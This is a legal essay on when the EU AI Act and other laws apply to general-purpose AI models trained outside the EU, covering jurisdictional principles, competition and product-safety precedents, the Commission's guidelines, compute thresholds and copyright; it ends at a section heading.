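# Regulating AI Models Trained Abroad Through Access to the Market

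## Which connections can a law use to reach an AI model made abroad?

Whether a law on artificial intelligence covers a model from another country depends on what links the model to the state making the law. Lawyers call such a link a connecting factor. It may be where the model was trained, where the company has its seat, or where the model is sold, is used or has an effect. A training-location rule covers models trained in the regulating territory, while a market-placement rule covers models offered or supplied there, wherever they were trained. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a market-placement rule for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which other firms can build into many products. California's law on the largest models covers whoever trained them, without specifying where, and New York's covers models developed, deployed or operating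 in the state.

### The stages of a model's life

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by international experts, divides model development into overlapping stages and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. The stages can also take place in different countries.

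The first connection is the training data. Developers and data workers collect an immense number of examples, many from the internet, then clean and filter them, and some of the labelling still takes a lot of human labour. The people who created the material, the people it describes and the workers who label it may live on different continents, and a law could use any of them as its connection to the model. Copyright is difficult to use this way because copyright law is territorial and the copying may take place on a server abroad. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) analyses a European Parliament report that proposes applying EU copyright rules to training outside the EU and barring models that fail to meet them from the EU market. This would regulate the use of data by controlling the sale of models. The report is not binding, and whether world trade rules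 would allow such a bar is an open question.

Laws measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with a trillion weights that trains on 50 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would finish that run in about 87 days. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

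Training a large model requires a data centre, and the company that operates it may come from a different state than the one where it stands. A state may therefore have a link to a training run abroad through the company that owns or manages the machines, separate from any link to the developer who rents them. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value. The 48% figure is rough, because it uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity and the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a scheme by Hawkins and colleagues that also considers the nationality of the firm that sold the chips.

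A model's finished weights are much easier to move than the hardware used to train them. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fit on one hard drive and can be sent over an ordinary gigabit connection in under five hours. A law that applied only where the weights are stored would therefore be easy to evade.

Developers release models in two main ways. A developer can keep the weights and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests over the internet to a model running on the developer's servers. Or the developer can release an open-weight model, publishing the weights for anyone to download and run. The difference matters a great deal for jurisdiction because an API provider can often choose which countries to serve. *Beyond Training* describes region controls at the big cloud companies and a list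 of supported countries at OpenAI, and rates restrictions of this kind as deployable today. The publisher of open weights gives up most of that control because it cannot recall the copies. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* also reports the safety report's finding that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

The last two connections are the place where a model is used and the place where its effects are felt, which can also differ. A user in one country may send a request to a server in a second and use the answer to defraud someone in a third. Some rules depend on the place of use. In the UK, the competition authority's 2026 requirements on crediting publishers cover only AI services "shown to UK end users". Recital 22 of the AI Act, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes, goes a little further by covering foreign providers of AI systems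 whose output is "intended to be used in the Union", even if the system itself never enters the Union.

### Making a rule and making it stick

Having a connecting factor gets a state only part of the way. International law separates the power to prescribe, which is a state's authority to make its law apply to some person or conduct, from the power to enforce, its authority and practical ability to compel compliance. (Between them sits a power to adjudicate, the authority of its courts to decide cases.)

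The distinction between enforcement and prescription goes back to 1927, when the Permanent Court of International Justice had to decide whether Turkey could try a French national over a collision on the high seas between the French steamer Lotus and a Turkish vessel. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) draws from the judgment the principles that still govern the subject. A state may not enforce its law in another state's territory unless a rule of international law, such as a treaty, specifically permits it. The rule on prescription is much less strict, and lets a state regulate foreign conduct if it has a sufficient connection to that conduct. The court's own wording was looser still and seemed to let states legislate for the whole world unless a specific rule forbade it, but Kamminga finds that state practice does not support this.

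A state can therefore have the power to make a rule without the power to enforce it abroad. A parliament may validly require a foreign developer to document how it trained a model, but the state's officials are still not allowed to enter the developer's offices abroad to collect the documents. If the company ignores a fine, the state can seize the company's local assets, if it has any, or ask another government for help. European privacy regulators have had this problem with companies that have no presence in the Union. Other governments may also push back. In 1982 the United States forbade non-US firms to export oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 it passed a law penalising foreign firms that dealt in property expropriated by Cuba. Affected states protested and passed "blocking statutes" to counter these measures, and the United States eventually suspended enforcement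 of both.

### The accepted grounds

Territory is the least controversial connection. A state may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders, including a training run in a local data centre. A rule based on training location therefore needs no other connection.

Nationality is just as well established a connection. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies, so a developer's home state can regulate it wherever it trains its models. Richardson and colleagues point out that states can use the same principle to regulate data centre operators, who could keep records or enforce rules for their home government. They add that several governments may claim authority over the same facility at once, and that a claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim, the company cooperates, or an agreement between states provides for it.

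The effects principle allows a state to regulate foreign conduct that produces substantial effects on its territory. Lawyers do not quite agree on where this ground sits. Richardson and colleagues treat it as part of territory, whereas the American Law Institute's restatement of foreign relations law, which H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States* reproduces in part, gives it a section of its own. Kamminga reports that there is no universal agreement on its precise contents, and warns more generally against treating any of these principles as a licence. States, he writes, "pick and choose" from them to justify policies they already want. (His list also has grounds for threats to a state's essential interests, for injury to its nationals and for crimes such as genocide. He describes these chiefly as grounds of criminal jurisdiction, and AI product rules have not so far leaned on them.)

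### Where the market-placement rule comes from

Competition law tested the effects principle first, because a price-fixing agreement can do damage far from where it was made. The classic American case is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called Alcoa. Aluminium producers from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Canada had used a jointly owned Swiss company to restrain output. Their 1931 agreement set quotas, and their 1936 agreement imposed royalties on excess production instead. Although neither was signed in the United States, Judge Learned Hand held that the agreements were unlawful "if they were intended to affect imports and did affect them". The 1931 agreement did not meet this test, since the members had decided almost at once that it should not cover imports. The 1936 agreement did cover imports, and the court held that it broke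 US antitrust law.

Hand's test requires intention as well as effect. Hand declined to assume that Congress meant to punish "all whom its courts can catch" for conduct with no consequences in the United States. He also said that he was applying only American law. He expected other states ordinarily to recognise liability for foreign conduct that has effects in the country imposing it, but a US court could not decide that for them.

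The European Court of Justice's *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), known as Wood Pulp, reached a similar result more cautiously. The European Commission had fined pulp producers from Finland, Canada and the United States, all with registered offices outside the Community, for coordinating the prices they charged European customers. The producers objected that the Commission was regulating foreign conduct merely because of its economic repercussions. The court avoided ruling on whether such effects were enough by separating the forming of the agreement from its implementation. It held that the place of implementation decides which law applies, because relying on the place of formation would give companies "an easy means of evading" the rules. The producers had implemented their agreement by selling in the common market, and it made no difference whether they sold through a local branch or directly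 from abroad. The court therefore treated the case as one of ordinary territorial jurisdiction. It also saw no conflict with US law, which allowed export cartels but did not require them. The court ruled in favour of a trade association that had recommended prices but had played no separate part in implementing them.

The distinction between formation and implementation carries over only partly to AI, where training would correspond to formation and supply to implementation. The evasion argument still applies, because a rule that depended on where training happened would encourage developers to train elsewhere. But the Commission punished the pricing of the European sales, whereas a duty about how to train a model concerns conduct that may be over before the first European customer appears.

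In *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), the European Court of Justice openly accepted effects in the Union as a basis for applying EU competition law. Part of the case concerned Intel's agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, about processors for delivery in China. Intel objected that it had sold Lenovo nothing in Europe. The court rejected this objection and held that EU competition law applies when it is foreseeable that conduct will have an immediate and substantial effect in the Union. Probable effects are enough, and a court should consider the company's strategy as a whole rather than divide it into parts whose effects are too small to matter. Intel's strategy was to keep Lenovo notebooks with a rival's chips off the market everywhere, including Europe. The facts are much like those of an AI supply chain in which one party supplies a model to another, which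 builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe. But *Intel* is a competition case, and although it permits the legislature to reach such a supplier, it does not show that any AI law does.

Article 3(2) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers organisations with no establishment in the Union if their processing of personal data relates to offering goods or services to people in the Union, paid or free, or to monitoring those people's behaviour there. The offer must be directed at people in the Union. Having a website that they can open is not enough, but pricing in a European currency or delivering to a member state is evidence that the offer is directed at them. An Australian news service sold only to Australians stays outside the regulation even when a subscriber reads it on holiday in Germany.

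The origin of data is also a weaker connection than people often suppose. Article 3(2) of the GDPR does not apply to a developer with no establishment in the Union merely because it trained a model on EU residents' personal data. Someone would first have to show that the training related to an offer to people in the Union or to monitoring them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) suggests that training on the personal data of any EU residents probably violated the GDPR, which seems too broad for such developers.

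Product-safety law is the closest analogy. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), companies may put only safe products on the market. "Making available" means any supply on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, and "placing on the market" means the first such supply. An online offer counts if it targets consumers in the Union. Placing a product on the market brings its earlier design and manufacture under the regulation, even if they took place abroad. The manufacturer must have designed and made the product to the safety standard and analysed its risks beforehand.

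The AI Act takes the same approach as EU product-safety law. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act's conformity checks for AI systems as modelled on that law, and its rules as covering providers who place models on the EU market, wherever they are established. The Act also keeps the definition of placing on the market almost word for word. However, a toy from overseas usually has an importer, a person inside the Union who is responsible for it, while Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #3* (2024) notes that the Act's importer and distributor roles exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models.

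### An example company

Suppose a company incorporated in country A trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a rented data centre in country B. The company has $2 billion in yearly revenue and no office in the European Union or the United States, and it serves customers worldwide over the internet. It is well above the size thresholds in the EU, California and New York laws, so any doubt about whether those laws cover it will be about geography.

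Country A can make rules for the company because the company is its national, and can enforce them against the company's directors and bank accounts. Country B can regulate the training run because it takes place on its territory. It can also stop the run, if necessary through an order to the data centre, but it loses much of that leverage once the run is over and the company has copied the weights elsewhere. If the data centre's operator is American, the United States has a nationality link to the operator but not to the developer.

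The company has customers in the EU, although it is based and trained its model elsewhere. On the reasoning of Wood Pulp and the GDPR, having customers there is enough to give the EU the power to prescribe. Its power to enforce is more limited, because the company has no staff or offices in the EU, and an inspector from Brussels has no authority in A or B. Without anyone's permission, the EU can reach only the parts of the business in its own territory, such as a customer in Lyon and the payment that customer makes.

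## When does a foreign-trained model count as placed on the EU market?

Under international law, the example company's customer in Lyon is enough of a link for the European Union to regulate the company. Whether the AI Act actually does so depends on one article, four definitions, and the European Commission's interpretation of those definitions.

### The wording of the Act

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever those providers have their seat. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, has the current wording of the article and of the definitions in Article 3 behind it:

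- A *provider* develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether it charges for the model or not (Article 3(3)).
- *Placing on the market* is, as in product-safety law, the first *making available* on the Union market (Article 3(9)).
- *Making available* is supply "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, paid or free (Article 3(10)).
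- A *general-purpose AI model* shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different downstream systems. The definition leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market (Article 3(63)).

This test does not include the place of training or the location of the servers or weights. The definition of a general-purpose model uses the word "trained", but only to describe the method (a large amount of data, with self-supervision at scale). Article 2(1)(a) therefore covers a model that a company trains in Brazil and sells in Paris. It does not cover a model sold only in Brazil, even if the company trains it in Paris.

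Who did the training doesn't matter much, either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a company that pays a laboratory to develop a model and then markets it is the provider, and the laboratory is not. When a consortium commissions a model, the provider is usually the coordinator.

The definition of a general-purpose model is vague, so the Commission has added a rough numerical criterion. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft guidelines had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because its example models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not think those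 models were typical of what the Act should cover. The criterion has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The example company's model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 3,000 times the threshold, so it clearly qualifies if it can do the usual range of language tasks.

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models already placed on the market by then, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Placing on the market means first supplying the model in the Union, so a model on sale in the United States since 2024 that reached its first European customer in September 2025 gets no extra time. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training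 run as part of the same model, so an update from the provider is not a new placement.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act but did not change the test for when a model is placed on the market. It altered the paragraphs of Article 2 on product-related high-risk systems and on data protection, and added one on overlaps with product law. In Article 3 it reworded the definition of a safety component and added definitions of small and medium-sized companies. In the chapter on general-purpose models it changed only Article 56(6), which concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The change that matters to foreign developers is in Article 75, which now makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a provider, or another firm in the same group, builds on the provider's own model. A foreign developer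 that sells both a model and a chatbot in Europe will therefore usually deal with the same regulator for both.

### What counts as supplying a model

"Supply" is a term from the law of goods, and it fits some ways of selling AI badly. For example, a developer that sells access through an API never hands over the model. Recital 97 of the Act partly addresses this problem by naming software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of placing a model on the market. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, and they help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

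The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, later numbered C(2025) 7719, extend the list. A developer also places a model on the market by offering it for the first time in the Union through a cloud computing service, by copying it onto a customer's own machines, or by building it into a web chatbot or an app in an app store. The last item is certain internal uses of a model, which raise separate difficulties.

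The chatbot and app examples depend on another part of recital 97. When a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and makes that system available, the model also counts as placed on the market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* (2025) calls this a legal fiction, which seems right, since someone who types a question into a chatbot receives an answer, not the model. The fiction is needed because, without it, a developer that kept its model to itself and sold only the chatbot would have the duties of a system provider but not those of a model provider.

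The list is less helpful on geography. Eight of its nine examples contain the phrase "on the Union market", and Orrick's comparison shows that the Commission made the examples EU-specific only in the final version. A developer can learn from the list that selling API access is a form of supply, but not whether an API available worldwide counts as available "on the Union market".

To determine when a model is placed on the EU market, the Commission refers to its Blue Guide, a 2022 handbook on EU product rules. According to CMS's *2022 Blue Guide*, the main criterion for online sales is whether the seller targets end users in the EU. Baker McKenzie's *Update of the content of the European Commission's Blue Guide* (2023) lists delivery to the EU, acceptance of payment from EU users, and the use of EU languages as evidence of targeting. Noerr reports that the guide defines an end user as a person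 or company resident or established in the Union. These criteria resemble the GDPR's rule on directing an offer at people in the Union, though the Blue Guide's were clearly written with physical goods in mind.

None of this guidance binds a court. The European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and that each case needs its own assessment. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) similarly finds the examples of placing on the market useful but not sufficient on their own. Still, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A developer can rely on a narrower reading of the Act, but may have to defend that reading in court.

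### Supply through another company

Developers often sell their models to other companies, which build them into their own products. The guidelines call the developer the upstream actor and the buyer the downstream actor. If the example company licenses its model to a firm that makes a customer-service assistant, that firm is the downstream actor.

If the firm is in Lyon, the company places its model on the Union market when it first gives the firm access, even if the firm never finishes its assistant. The company is the provider of the model. The firm may become the provider of the assistant, which is an AI system and is covered by separate rules.

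Suppose instead that the firm is in Singapore, where it receives the model and builds the assistant, and that a year later it starts selling the assistant to shops in Lyon. The example company has dealt with nobody in Europe. In the Commission's view, the model still reaches the Union market when the assistant does, and the example company is the model's provider. The Commission says this is because all general-purpose models used in the Union should comply with the Act.

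There is one way out for the company. If it has excluded the distribution and use of the model on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", then the firm in Singapore becomes the provider of the model as well as of the assistant. The exclusion has to extend to building the model into systems intended for the Union. It would presumably not be enough for the company to announce that it has no plans to sell in Europe, because this tells the firm nothing about what the firm may do. A term in the licence is the obvious method, but the guidelines contain no model wording, and the Commission does not discuss whether the company must also try to enforce the term. (This exception, too, was missing from the draft, according to Orrick.)

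The best textual argument for the Singapore rule is the phrase "for distribution or use on the Union market" in Article 3(10) of the Act. On one reading, those words describe where the model is going rather than where it is handed over, so a supply in Singapore can be a supply for use in Lyon. That reading would also explain the exception, since a developer that has ruled out European use has clearly not supplied the model for it, and the Commission's footnote to the exception cites Article 3(10).

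The Commission's position is weakest when the developer never thought about Europe. The Commission treats the developer's silence as if it had meant the model to go there, and the guidelines do not require that the developer knew, or could have known, of the firm's European sales. A provider from outside the Union must normally appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market, but this developer may learn of the placement only afterwards. A court might well require that the European sales were foreseeable, as the Court of Justice required of effects on competition in *Intel*.

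The exception also has a textual problem. Under Article 3(3), a provider develops a model or has one developed. The firm in Singapore only licensed a finished model, yet the Commission would treat it as the provider. Without the exception, a developer could exclude the EU in its licence, the model could still arrive there inside somebody else's product, and nobody would be responsible for it. That is a reason the Act should cover such firms, but the definition doesn't obviously include them. The firm would also have to document a training process that it knows little about.

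### Firms that modify a model

A downstream firm can also become a provider by changing the model. Many firms fine-tune models, training them further on their own data, but the Act does not specify when this creates a new model with a new provider. The European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

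The example company's model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it is 10^26 FLOP. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a firm in Lyon that retrained all of the model's trillion weights would cross this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, a third of the 50 trillion in the original run. In general, a firm that retrains all of a model's weights crosses the threshold when it uses more than a third as much data as the original developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold because, with a fixed one, a firm working on a large model would reach the limit with much less data than a firm working on a small model.

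If the firm does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP otherwise. For the firm in Lyon, a third would be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or some 560 billion tokens. That is a thirtieth of the figure that would apply if the developer had disclosed its training compute, so disclosure helps the developer's customers.

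Few firms come close to these amounts. The Commission describes the test as mainly forward-looking, and its FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A firm that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification, such as documenting the new training data. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the firm must notify the Commission, which presumes that the modified model is one too.

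Compute is a poor measure of some changes. A firm can undo much of a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the original compute, which could greatly change the model's risks. The Commission calls its compute threshold "indicative", so it could still treat such a firm as a provider, though a firm that had relied on the threshold could fairly object. If the firm is not a provider, it is unclear who is responsible for the modified model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds no answer in either the Act or the guidelines.

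Fine-tuning through an API makes it harder to determine who has modified the model, because the customer supplies the data while the developer keeps the weights and runs the training. The Commission would decide this case by case, and regards control of the weights as an important factor. The foreign developer may therefore well be the one modifying the model, in which case the result is a later stage of its own model.

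### When only the output reaches Europe

Article 2(1)(c) has a wider reach than Article 2(1)(a), but it concerns AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. It applies the Act to providers and deployers in countries outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.

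Suppose a recruitment consultancy in country A builds a screening tool on the example company's model, runs the tool on its own premises, and sends a ranked list of applicants to an employer in Lyon. Article 2(1)(c) covers the consultancy because the employer uses the list in the Union, but it does not cover the example company as the model's developer. The Commission's supply-chain rule does not cover the company either, because that rule applies when someone places the system on the Union market or puts it into service there, and the screening tool has never left country A.

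Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but it does not mention models. Since point (a) does name models, the natural conclusion is that the legislature left them out of point (c) deliberately. Mondaq's *Commission Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, a notice by the law firm Arnold & Porter, therefore goes too far in telling life-sciences companies outside the EU that the Act applies to them if the output of their general-purpose model is used in the EU. The warning may still be sensible, particularly since a company that offers a model often also offers a system built on it, and point (c) can reach the system.

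The difference between supplying a model and supplying its output can be small. An employer in Lyon that sends its own prompts to the example company's API receives only output, as the consultancy's client does. But the employer can use the model for whatever it likes, while the client can only read the list it receives. Recital 97 also expressly treats API access as a way of placing a model on the market.

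### Difficult cases

Suppose the example company uploads its weights to a public repository in the United States that anyone can download from. The European Commission counts an upload to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market" as a placement, and anyone in Lyon can download these weights. The provider is the company, not the repository's operator.

The company could reply that it has targeted nobody in Europe, and that under the GDPR a website does not fall within EU law just because Europeans can open it. The Blue Guide's signs of targeting do little to settle this, because a free download involves no payment or physical delivery, and a description in English proves little when English is an official language of the EU. The structure of the Act supports the Commission's reading. Article 53(2) relieves providers of open-source models without systemic risk of some of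 their duties, which would be pointless if free downloads could not be placements. This shows that a free download *can* be a placement, but not that every worldwide upload is one, and a court might hesitate over an obscure model that no European had noticed. The Commission's reading will probably hold for a big commercial release that does not exclude the EU.

If the company excludes the EU in its licence, a European firm that builds the model into a product becomes the provider under the supply-chain rule. That firm probably cannot use the open-source exemption, because the Commission requires an open-source licence to allow use more or less without restriction, and this licence excludes the EU.

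*A user with a VPN.* A virtual private network (VPN) makes a person's internet traffic appear to come from another country by routing it through a server there. Suppose the example company refuses European customers in its terms and blocks European addresses, but someone in Lyon gets access through a server in Canada. The guidelines do not discuss this case. The user is certainly an EU end user, because the Blue Guide's definition depends on where a person resides, not on where their traffic seems to come from. But the company has not targeted that user and has tried to keep such users out, so it probably has not supplied the model for use on the Union market.

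The conclusion would change if the block were a pretence. A company that turns away French addresses but accepts French bank cards and sends invoices to Lyon is taking payment from EU users, which is one of the Blue Guide's signs of targeting. But under the residence test, serving a Canadian subscriber on holiday in Paris should not bring the company under the Act, just as the Australian news service stays outside the GDPR.

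*A free research release.* Charging nothing does not take a developer outside the Act, since the definitions cover free supply. What can take it outside is the requirement of a commercial activity. A university laboratory in Canada that publishes weights so that other researchers can check its results is probably not engaged in one. The Commission's reason for raising the compute criterion to 10^23 FLOP fits this view, although a footnote about a threshold is thin support for an exemption. (The Act also has specific exclusions for scientific research and for work before a model reaches the market.)

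A company that releases a model free of charge "for research only" is in a weaker position, because free releases can attract customers and staff, and a court could easily see the release as part of the company's business. The label may even leave the company worse off, since the guidelines don't count a licence limited to research or non-commercial use as open-source. The company would then miss the open-source exemption, which it could have had by letting anyone use the model for any purpose.

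The hardest case combines the two situations. Someone builds the Canadian laboratory's model into a product and sells the product in Lyon. Read literally, the supply-chain rule makes the laboratory the provider unless it has excluded the EU. Yet the laboratory never supplied anything in the course of a commercial activity, which Article 3(10) requires, and the guidelines give no example of this kind. The Act ought to prevail over the guidelines, but that again leaves unclear who the provider is.

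The definitions set no minimum for users, market share or European revenue, so the first supply is enough, even if it is to a single customer. If the example company sells API access to its customer in Lyon and has not excluded the EU, it has placed its model on the Union market.

The company might object that the customer found it unprompted, through a website with prices in dollars and no European advertising. That objection has some force before the sale but much less afterwards. For goods, Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022) quotes the Blue Guide as treating physical delivery to an end user in the EU as "irrefutable confirmation" that the product is on the EU market. Knowingly opening an API account for a business in Lyon is much the same as delivering a product there, although nothing physical changes hands.

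It is less clear whether the company had placed the model on the market earlier, when it opened its API worldwide but nobody in Europe had signed up. Article 3(10) requires a supply, which suggests it had not. Under the Blue Guide, a targeted offer can be enough, though Baker McKenzie reports that the guide also distinguishes an online sale from the first placing of a product on the market. A careful developer would assume the earlier date, because the model's training compute is 30 times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and the strictest duties would apply from the first sale.

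## Do the EU duties reach back into training done outside the EU?

The example company becomes a provider, with duties under the AI Act, when it sells API access to its customer in Lyon. By then it has finished the training run in country B, but several of the duties concern that run. Some only require records of it. Others concern what the company did during the run, and one can fall due before the run ends.

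### Records of the training

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that covers training and testing, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The AI Office can ask to see it. The European Commission says in its FAQ that this documentation includes the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy consumption. A provider must also give downstream firms separate information, including the type and origin of the training data, and must publish a summary of the content it trained on. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) reports that the AI Office published the template for that summary on 24 July 2025, which was nine days before the duty began to apply.

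These EU duties don't prescribe how a developer trains a model. The company can follow country B's rules during the training run and satisfy the EU duties by accurately describing what it did. But a developer that decides late to offer its model in the EU may not have kept the information it needs. The example company rents its data centre, so the operator may be the only one with the electricity readings.

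The authorities must keep the technical documentation confidential, but anyone can read the summary. The European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* gives transparency as the summary's purpose, since little information is usually available about the data used to train these models. As a side effect, a publisher can use the summary in a lawsuit in the country where the training took place, under that country's law.

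The open-source exemption covers the two sets of documentation, but not the public summary or the copyright policy. It would not help the example company, because the Act presumes that the company's model has systemic risk.

### Conduct during the training

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

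The example company could still do much of its model evaluation after the training run, once the model is finished. The duty to assess risks reaches further back, because Article 55 covers risks to the Union that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The security duty also reaches back into training. During the run, the data centre in country B is presumably part of the model's physical infrastructure, and protecting it may mean controlling who enters a building on another continent. If someone copies the weights during the run, security measures that the company adopts later, before its first European sale, will not get them back.

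The Act's definitions suggest that the company owes these duties only from the first supply in the Union, not during the training run, because a company is not a provider until it places a model on the market. The European Commission uses an earlier date in at least one situation. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the Commission's FAQ.

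That moment comes early in a large run. The example company's hundred thousand chips together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so they pass 10^25 FLOP after 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, or just under three days. The run then continues for another 84 days.

### Notice before the training ends

The notification procedure also suggests that the duties start early. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk "or it becomes known that it will be met". The AI Act's *Recital 112* explains that developers can know before training is complete that a model will pass the threshold, because they allocate computing resources well in advance. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* reports that the AI Office has stressed the same point.

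The example company planned a run 30 times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it knew before training began that the run would pass it. If the company already meant to sell in Europe, its notice was due within two weeks of settling the plan. Even if the two weeks are counted from the moment the run passed the threshold, the notice was due by about the 17th day of training.

Article 52 puts the duty on "the relevant provider", which is most sensibly read to include developers that intend to place a model on the Union market. A strict reading of the definition of a provider would exclude a developer with a half-trained model, because it has not yet placed that model on any market. A court would probably avoid that reading, since it would make early notice almost meaningless and leave part of Article 52 without effect. Recital 112 also says that the notice helps the AI Office to "anticipate" the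 placing of such models on the market, which is only possible beforehand. The Commission's FAQ supports the broader reading by referring to the notification of models "to be placed on the EU market".

On this interpretation, a developer with no plans for Europe doesn't have to give notice, however large its training run. It is less clear what happens if the developer changes its mind. The two weeks start when the model reaches the compute threshold, not when the developer decides to sell, so read literally, the rule would make a company that chose to enter Europe a year after training about a year late. That can't be right for a company that had no duty at the time, so the period should presumably start when the company forms the intention. But the Commission would have good reason to doubt a developer that trained a model of this size, sold access to it worldwide, and said it hadn't thought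 of European customers until afterwards.

The notice only has to contain the information that shows the model meets the condition, and the provider can attach its arguments against classification. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified, it may designate it as one. According to Recital 112, early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open-source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

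### Copying that took place abroad

Copyright is the most disputed part of the subject. The Act appears to hold developers to EU rules for acts that EU copyright law does not itself cover.

Training a model involves copying many copyrighted works. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data. This permission does not cover works whose owners have reserved their rights, or "opted out". Owners of material on the public internet must opt out in a machine-readable way. A common method is a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not visit.

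Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act builds on these rules by requiring every provider to have a policy for complying with Union copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and complying with opt-outs. Recital 106 adds that providers should meet this duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place. The stated aim is to prevent any provider from gaining an advantage in the Union by applying lower copyright standards than the Union's own.

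João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, thinks that the recital cannot have this effect. The argument of Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Copyright is territorial. Under EU rules on choice of law, the law that governs an infringement is that of the country for which the owner claims protection, and it covers acts in that country.
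2. The act in training that copyright restricts is the copying. If a developer does all its copying outside the EU, the law of that place applies, and the opt-out in Article 4 does not.
3. Selling the finished model in the EU is a separate act. It involves no further text and data mining, so it cannot turn the earlier copying into a breach of Article 4.
4. Article 53(1)(c) requires compliance with Union copyright law, and that law has territorial limits. A developer that copied lawfully abroad has therefore complied.
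5. Recital 106 can't change the result, because it is only a recital.

Quintais illustrates this with an example from another scholar, Alexander Peukert. A company does all its data mining and training in Japan, whose copyright law on data mining differs from the EU's, and then offers the model in Europe. A European copyright owner who had opted out of data mining sues. A European court may not be able to hear the claim about the training. If it could, it would have to apply Japanese law, and the company would probably win.

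(Meta and Google supported the Lisbon Council's project for which Quintais wrote this policy brief, though it states that he worked independently. He had made most of the same argument in an earlier blog post, Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*.)

### Where the argument is open to attack

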